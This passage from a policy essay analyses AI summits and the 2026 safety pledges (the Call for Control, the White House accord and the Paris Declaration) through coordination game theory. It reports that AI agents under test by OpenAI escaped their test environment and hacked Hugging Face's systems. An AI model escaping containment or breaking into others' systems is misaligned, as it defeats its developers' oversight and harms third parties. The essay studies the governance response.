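The third fact is that competition was growing anyway. DeepSeek's new model startled the industry in the same weeks that Trump issued his first orders. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, cites forecasts that Chinese investment in AI would grow by 48% in 2025 to $98 billion, compared with about $110 billion of private investment in the United States. It also cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend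 $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. With that much money at stake, companies might have loosened their promises even if Biden's order had stayed in force.

The pace of the changes also suggests that competition explains them better than a political shock does. Companies loosened their promises one at a time from October 2024 to the summer of 2026, whereas a political shock should have produced a sharp break. The promises they gave up were also the ones that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage in a close race. Governments may still have contributed by failing to slow this down. Anthropic said it had hoped that governments would eventually take over part of the job, but no longer expected them to. If so, the governments' withdrawal took away help that companies had been waiting for. The damage from that would have been gradual and almost impossible to distinguish from the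 effects of competition in the record.

The claim that these expectations are fragile is plausible but lacks good direct evidence. A proper test would require a country whose government kept supporting restraint while its developers faced the same rivals. Britain comes closest, but an American company owns its only frontier developer.

### The case for changing the subject

Many people welcomed the new themes for reasons unrelated to the race. Bletchley was a small meeting of mostly rich countries. A government with no frontier developer has no frontier model to hold back, so a summit about restraint offers it little beyond the chance to observe. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI, and care more about access to computing power and data than about writing rules. For these countries, Paris and New Delhi finally addressed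 the right subject.

The older agenda also neglected harms that were already happening. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, criticised the Paris meeting in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* but called its statement "a welcome shift away" from the safety framing. The signatories discussed AI's energy use, a first for these summits, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Both problems affect far more people today than a model that evades human oversight.

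Business groups made an economic case. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a matter of safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) similarly described the New Delhi summit as a turn from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits. If the severe risks are small or distant, a year of delay in medicine or education loses real benefits and gains nothing in return. The dispute is about how dangerous frontier models are, and in the payoff table the business groups' position implies that joint restraint is worth less than 4.

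Vance's suspicion of incumbents also raises the possibility that the leading companies promoted safety to keep smaller ones out. That worry is reasonable for licences or expensive compliance rules, but it doesn't fit the Frontier Commitments, which placed no duties on companies that hadn't signed and let signatories choose their own limits. New York's law applies only to very large developers, so its costs fall on the incumbents.

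It is unclear whether the new themes delivered what their supporters wanted. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) accept that the New Delhi summit moved the debate away from a Western agenda, but argue that companies dominated it. Organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended, and the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo see the summits' change of theme from safety to action to impact as a move towards promoting national AI champions that pushed aside solidarity and social harms as well as safety.

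They also recall that the summit's best-known image was of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands on stage. Summits are supposed to help by producing public images of rivals acting together, and this one was widely shared as an image of the opposite. The gesture does not prove anything about either company's plans.

A broad agenda is compatible with joint restraint in principle, but restraint is a poor focal point when it has to compete for attention with six priorities or seven chakras. Restraint was the main subject of one text at Seoul, whereas in Paris frontier safety got part of a paragraph.

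### Better summits or different interests

Velasco and colleagues think better organisation could fix much of this. In their July 2026 briefing, they welcome the wider participation at Paris and New Delhi but want to stop it from displacing work on frontier AI. They propose running a broad meeting open to many countries alongside a narrower track on advanced AI. Technical meetings, a lasting secretariat and a jointly set agenda would keep the narrower track going when a host prefers another theme. In their first memo, from February 2025, they had already warned that the series needed a formal structure to keep producing results like the Frontier Commitments.

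This proposal is meant to keep the host from changing the focal point. The United States stayed in the institute network even while it refused to sign in Paris, which lends the proposal some support because it suggests that narrow technical work can survive political changes. But a separate track could lose the heads of state, whose presence, the same researchers say, had strengthened safety teams inside companies. Leaders might attend the popular track and send officials to the other, and a quiet meeting of officials creates much less common knowledge than a ceremony.

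Wilkinson and colleagues reject the premise because they think the obstacles lie in the players' interests, which no summit design can change. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and for now it prefers to shield them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Other governments are pursuing growth. In their account, the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness, and Britain promised regulation but focused on attracting American investment. Public bodies are also outspent. Britain first committed £100 million to its institute over two years, which is less than major developers spend in a week.

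Only part of this evidence shows that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government is in one if it wants to win regardless of what its rival does. China's objection to inspections does not show this, because it would also block an agreement between two governments that both preferred joint restraint but could not check on each other. The American ability to regulate at home does not settle the matter either, since a domestic law does nothing about a dangerous model built in China. If the obstacle is verification, better technical work could reduce it, and the proposed separate track looks more useful than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest.

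Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis. Cold War tensions blocked binding conventions on nuclear safety until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks around the world. Such a crisis can raise every government's estimate of the danger, which changes the payoffs. Because this happens in full view of the other governments, it also creates common knowledge without a summit. The opportunity passes as attention fades, so they want governments to prepare treaty texts with agreed red lines in advance and to give the safety institutes formal powers that take effect when a defined trigger occurs.

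## The pledges that followed the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. Chatham House had predicted that a crisis would open the way to agreement, citing Chernobyl and the 2007–08 financial crisis as examples. This incident was far smaller, but governments and rival developers all learned of the same danger, and between 21 September and 9 November they signed three new pledges. The pledges are a second test of whether a public event can coordinate restraint, this time after the leading developers had loosened their earlier promises.

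### An uneven alarm

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits the Hugging Face hack with setting off that autumn's push for safety measures. After the hack, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier. A legal advocacy group and a law firm also filed a class action in San Francisco, arguing that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents does not excuse the break-in. If they win, OpenAI will be penalized for carelessness, and none of the three pledges includes such a penalty.

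Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre responded to public warnings from AI developers, including one from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Støre argued that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Five days later, he helped launch the first of the pledges.

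Donald Trump was much less alarmed. He told reporters that frontier models would be used for good, and that when they weren't, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab them". That approach addresses criminals who misuse a model, but doesn't help much when the intruders are a developer's own AI agents.

The difference matters because joint restraint is stable in Roussel and colleagues' model only if both states fear a catastrophe enough. A widely publicized incident becomes common knowledge, but each government can still draw its own conclusion about the danger. Støre seems to have become more afraid, but Trump's remarks give a foreign government little reason to think that he did too.

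Investors may also have been an audience for the pledges. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A leader with fewer shareholders to satisfy might find it easier to hold a model back. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, and those backers will want a return too.

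### What the signatories promised

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its initial supporters, who include leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

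Few of the governments that signed the Call have a frontier developer to restrain. Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has two of the companies that signed at Seoul, but none of these is among the leaders. The Call could still help, since even governments without a leading developer can sometimes create a focal point. But developers in California and Beijing have little reason to expect each other to follow Norway and Finland. The signatories control large markets and could make testing a condition of selling there, though the Call does not propose this.

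Eight days later, Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the signatories for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most were chief executives, but OpenAI's was its president, Greg Brockman. In the one-page accord, the companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and keep the models from hacking. An independent outside auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the reports.

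Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalties. The companies still had some reason to fear displeasing him, because the Commerce Department had suspended one of Anthropic's models in June. But they cannot predict from the accord what would provoke another such order. The accord also commits them to fairly little, since they had already taken or promised some of the steps.

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 people, including Altman and Dario Amodei, for the third pledge on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use. The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale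 damage. Like the other two pledges, the Declaration has no penalty for signatories that break it.

### Who signed which

| Signatory | Call for Control, 21 September | White House accord, 29 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no | yes | no |
| China | no | no | no |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | yes | no | yes |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | no | no | yes |
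| European Commission and 15 other countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | governments only | yes | yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | governments only | yes | no |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | governments only | no | yes |
| Chinese developers | governments only | no | no |

The Call's column shows the countries on the list at launch. Other countries could still join, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

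The Paris column follows the Dutch government's list of nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Press reports gave the same totals as the Canadian list. The Canadian government said the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra governments on the Dutch list but not why Sakana AI is missing from it.

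The wording also varies between versions. In the Dutch text and the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories stress the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. Canada posted its version about an hour before the French presidency did, so it may just be an earlier draft. Verification is important, though, because developers that can't verify one another's restraint have to rely on trust.

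### One focal point or several

The only idea all three pledges share is checks by outsiders. The Call asks for independent evaluation of models, the accord for audits of a company's controls, and the Paris Declaration for developers to support evaluation by qualified outsiders. These pledges go further than the Seoul commitments, under which a company only had to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". After the autumn of 2026, a leading American developer could reasonably expect each of its main American rivals to allow some outside checks.

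The scope of the outside audit is less settled. Under the accord, an auditor could find a company's controls in good order without testing its newest model, and the company could then release that model without the evaluation the Call asks for. The auditors' reports also go to the company's board. Rivals would learn from them only what the company chose to publish, so an audit can't work as a shared signal for companies to hold back.

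Doubt about what a pledge requires can do as much damage as doubt about sincerity. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its rival will honour whatever it signed, but only 70% sure that the rival takes its pledge to require a delay after an alarming test. If the two doubts are independent, the chance of a delay is 63%, just below the two-thirds critical belief in the original payoff table. Clearer wording would raise the chance above that threshold even if nobody became more honest.

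The new pledges also divided companies that had made the same commitments in Seoul. All six companies in the White House accord had joined the Frontier Commitments, as had Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and three Chinese developers. In 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both of the pledges that companies could join. OpenAI can't learn from the Paris Declaration what Google has promised, and Mistral AI's promises under it don't bind Meta or xAI.

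A company that stayed away from Paris hasn't withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so they still cover more of the important developers than either new text. The later pledges could reinforce the Seoul commitments if signatories treated them as additions. The Paris signatories did so explicitly, naming the Frontier Commitments and the Call among the groundwork for their declaration. But each new pledge also gives companies more choice about which promise to discuss, and they will probably choose the one that makes them look best.

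Neither the Seoul commitments nor any of the three pledges sets a limit that every developer would recognise as the point to stop. The Call comes closest to a joint response, because governments would meet if a capability threshold were crossed. But its signatories left the thresholds undefined and agreed only to explore an institution that could call the meeting. They also didn't say what governments would do once they met, and companies could keep releasing models during the talks.

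Trump's plans for overseeing the accord might have been more useful here than the accord itself. He said he would name an overseer within days, after consulting the industry, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A committee that saw the audits of all six companies could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing the others' secrets. Such a committee would be close to the mediator that Farrell and Rabin describe. Its members would need some independence from the companies and from a president who wants American developers to win. Outsiders can also check the appointments more easily than any other part of the accord, because a White House committee is more visible than a report to a company's board.

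### What the companies thought they had signed

The accord's signatories described it differently from the first day. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start. Amodei agreed, and said that how to deal with the technology's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

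Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that there was no conflict between innovation and safety, though he also described the developers as "moving together as one", which sounds like the joint restraint that a focal point is supposed to produce. If there is no such conflict, a developer loses nothing by holding back and there is no coordination problem to solve. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and gains when they all build faster, so its signature is a poor guide to what a developer would give up.

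The accord fits the regulation reading of voluntary promises at least as well as the focal-point reading. Duball calls it a stopgap, made while Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation. The companies offered to police themselves, and the government accepted. They also agreed that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so some threat of legislation remains. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had no faith in this approach, and called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. Liability and regulation would change the developers' payoffs, and may be the most practical way to change those dynamics.

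A defender of the accord could point out that it brought the heads of rival companies together within weeks of an embarrassing failure. No earlier pledge had Trump's support, and xAI and Meta might not have signed anything that he opposed. For American developers worried mainly about each other, that could be more useful than a stricter text that half of them ignored. But they did not agree on what any of them should do after another incident, and the accord would be much more useful if they had.

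### What the Paris Declaration kept from Seoul

The Paris signatories reused much of the accountability part of the Frontier Commitments. Developers again promised to work on clear governance, with defined responsibilities and adequate resources, and they added independent oversight. They also kept the two dangers that ministers had named at Seoul and gave cyberattacks equal weight, as one would expect after the Hugging Face incident.

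The pledges that followed the 2026 incidents left out the most demanding part of the earlier commitments, the promise to hold back a model if the company can't keep its risks below the company's own threshold. The Paris Declaration sets no thresholds and does not oblige developers to hold back a model. It includes shutdown mechanisms but no rule for when to use them.

Still, a developer can't pause safely if it can't stop its own agents, and the Seoul text was weak on what happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke out while it was still testing them. A mechanism that works during training and internal use would deal with that kind of accident much better than a test just before launch. It would also supply one of the tools that more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for in July so that developers could slow down together. Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, signed the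 Declaration alongside OpenAI, which suggests it thought these promises worth having.

Some of the promises come with generous exceptions. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company with poor practices could continue them and still claim to comply. The signatories committed more firmly to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI that presumably means the American government, whose framework for testing models was still secret in September. Rivals can't predict much about a company's behaviour from its promise to comply with a standard they haven't seen.

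In the most promising addition, the signatories committed to early warning systems and recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. They also mentioned "precursor signals", signs of trouble that come before any serious harm. If OpenAI had to tell its rivals within days that its agents had escaped a test, every developer would receive the same warning and know that the others had it. So far the signatories have agreed only that such sharing is valuable, and Google, Meta and xAI would be outside the system.

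CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Declaration has no penalties for breaking it. Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the declaration cannot work without penalties. In a stag hunt, the lack of shared limits is the bigger problem, because developers need to know which models a promise covers and when it requires them to stop.

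Macron responded to such doubts by saying he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, the sharing of alerts, and the responsibility of developers. But the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

### Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials spent much of 2026 arguing about how Chinese developers had caught up. In bilateral talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a standard technique. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that the US government saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap.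 People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American view is right, Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, so an American pause would slow them too. A lone American pause would then be less dangerous than its opponents fear, and the payoff from holding back alone would be somewhat above 0. Officials who complain most about distillation therefore have less reason than others to say that a pause would hand China the lead. The effect is smaller if copying is only one of several factors in Chinese progress.

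Western leaders were not offering China much of a role anyway. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, Macron urged democracies to cooperate first and talked of keeping advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, SecurityWeek reports. Altman told the same leaders that the world needed an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. A standard can't be globally accepted without China, so the two proposals are hard to combine. A club of democracies might reassure American developers about each other, but it would not constrain China, the rival they most often cite as a reason to keep going.

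After the White House meeting, Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of pacing, said that companies had to work together to win the race "and win safely". That can't have reassured anyone in Beijing either. He was speaking at an event hosted by a president who cares a great deal about American dominance, and he may have chosen his words to suit his host. A Chinese developer could not tell from the transcript whether American companies would stop if it did.

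Brookings took the summer's forums as evidence of a widening divide between the United States and China. The divide narrowed little in the autumn. Of the three pledges, the United States signed only the one its president had hosted, and China signed none. At Bletchley in 2023, both countries had agreed to the same description of the danger.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government is now trying to get them into one agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global deal on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Britain did not sign the Call at its launch but did so in Paris. After that meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. On 12 November, Britain also agreed to work with Norway on subjects including AI security and international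 governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Norway isn't a member of the G20, so working with Britain may be its best chance to present ideas from the Call to the American and Chinese governments.

Burnham set out the proposed Manchester Compact on 30 November. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

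The G20's main attraction is its membership, which includes the United States, China and most other countries with a frontier developer. None of the autumn's pledges covered all these countries. But G20 members usually work by consensus, and a text that the United States and China both accept may be as loose as the New Delhi declaration. The Compact will also have to compete for attention with the Geneva summit, due the same year, and with the UN institution proposed in the Call.

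"Humans must always keep control" is a better slogan than a list of priorities because it is easy to remember and hard to oppose. As a focal point, it is weak for the same reason as "intolerable risk", because companies can sincerely disagree about what counts. If a developer's agents write most of its code under the supervision of a few engineers, the developer could say that humans are in control, and a rival could disagree. Schelling's respondents, by contrast, would have known when they had reached Grand Central. The Compact would be more useful if it named something that others can check, such as a kind of self-improvement that no company may start before an outside test.

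Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. He may have good reasons, since a British law could not reach most of the leading developers' work in California or China. But his position also resembles that of a company that will hold back only once its rivals do. If other governments do the same, each will wait for the principles before legislating, and the principles may be weaker because no government has shown that it is ready to act on them.
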